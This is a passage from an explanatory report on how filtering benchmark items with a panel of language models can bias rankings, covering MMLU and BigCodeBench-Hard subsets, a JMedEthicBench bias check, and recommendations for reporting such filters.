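| A Llama-2-7B descendant and an outside model | 770 | 315 | 34–44 |

Outside models that scored clearly above chance kept their order about as well as they did in the matched subsets. The additional changes in order involved models that scored near chance and, above all, the Llama-2-7B descendants, which switched order with outside models in 41% of pairs.

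The panel's filter may not have caused even that excess. The matched subsets were still up to about two points easier than the surviving questions, and the later expert review also affected which questions survived. If the panel voted on the same 14,042 questions that Li used, its filter left about 8,160, so the review removed or reworded around 1,600 more. Experts had marked the answers to 350 MMLU questions as wrong and another 385 questions as unsuitable. Removing or rewording questions could also have changed the order of some models, and the published dataset does not separate the two steps. The panel's votes would resolve much of this uncertainty by showing which questions remained after its filter alone.

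On BigCodeBench-Hard, by contrast, filtering disturbed the ranking no more than shortening the test would have. The benchmark keeps 148 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks, also selected partly by how many models solved them. Li found that 935 of 11,628 pairs of models changed order between the full set and the hard set. Random sets of 148 tasks changed the order of 615 to 975 pairs, and no reversal was established.

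### A check that found no advantage

Some benchmarks keep the items on which panel members do well, which reverses the expected bias. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can resist pressure to violate medical ethics in Japanese conversations. They began with 3,350 harmful requests and kept the 1,935 that at least two of five models refused. Refusing is the correct response, so by the reverse of Li's argument, a panel member's own vote can only help its score. Liu, Li and colleagues recognised this risk and checked for it.

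The check relied mainly on two comparisons of safety scores, which run from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model both on the panel and in the evaluation, scored 9.06, while Claude Opus 4.1, which had not voted, scored 9.36. The 15 models from the panel's five families scored about 1.1 points higher on average than the three from other families, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). Liu and colleagues concluded that the scores reflect real differences in safety.

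Neither comparison could have detected a bias of the size Li found. Opus may be safer than Sonnet, so the first comparison does not show what Sonnet would have scored if another model had voted in its place. In the second, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups ran from 0.03 to 2.11, which implies a standard error of about 0.5. A study with that much uncertainty would reliably detect only a true difference of at least about 1.5 points.

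On BigCodeBench, the own-vote penalty for a five-model panel would be about seven percentage points. On a scale from 1 to 10, that equals about 0.6 points, which only Sonnet would lose. The 0.66 percentage points that relatives lost would equal 0.06 points. These conversions are rough because the two benchmarks measure different things. Any bias was probably weaker here, because the panel voted on single requests, while the scores came from longer conversations built around them.

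Liu and colleagues acknowledge that three outside models are too few and that some bias may remain. A more precise check would be to replace Sonnet's votes with another model's, select the requests again, and compare Sonnet's scores on the two sets. This requires only the stored refusals and enough scored conversations for the requests that are added or dropped.

### What to report about a filter

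Li recommends that anyone who filters a benchmark with models name the panel and each member's model family, state the exact rule, including how it handles ties, and publish every member's result on every candidate item. Wang and colleagues named their panel and gave the rule, but they did not publish the members' results, so nobody can rerun their filter with a different panel.

He also recommends that anyone comparing models on such a benchmark state whether any of them, or a related model, was on the panel, and report those models separately. They should also state whether the scores come from the same answers that were used as votes. If so, the direction of the bias from a model's own vote is known, but if the models answered again, it has to be measured.

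Changing the panel solves only part of the problem. Adding members reduces the penalty from a model's own vote, but not the penalty from the votes of related models. Spreading membership across model lines reduces the disadvantage of any one line, though Li did not test whether the resulting ranking is more accurate. Zheng and Yang chose items using models from half of the owners and scored models from the other half, so no model was scored on items it helped to choose. But developers often build on each other's models, so a related model from another owner may still have voted.
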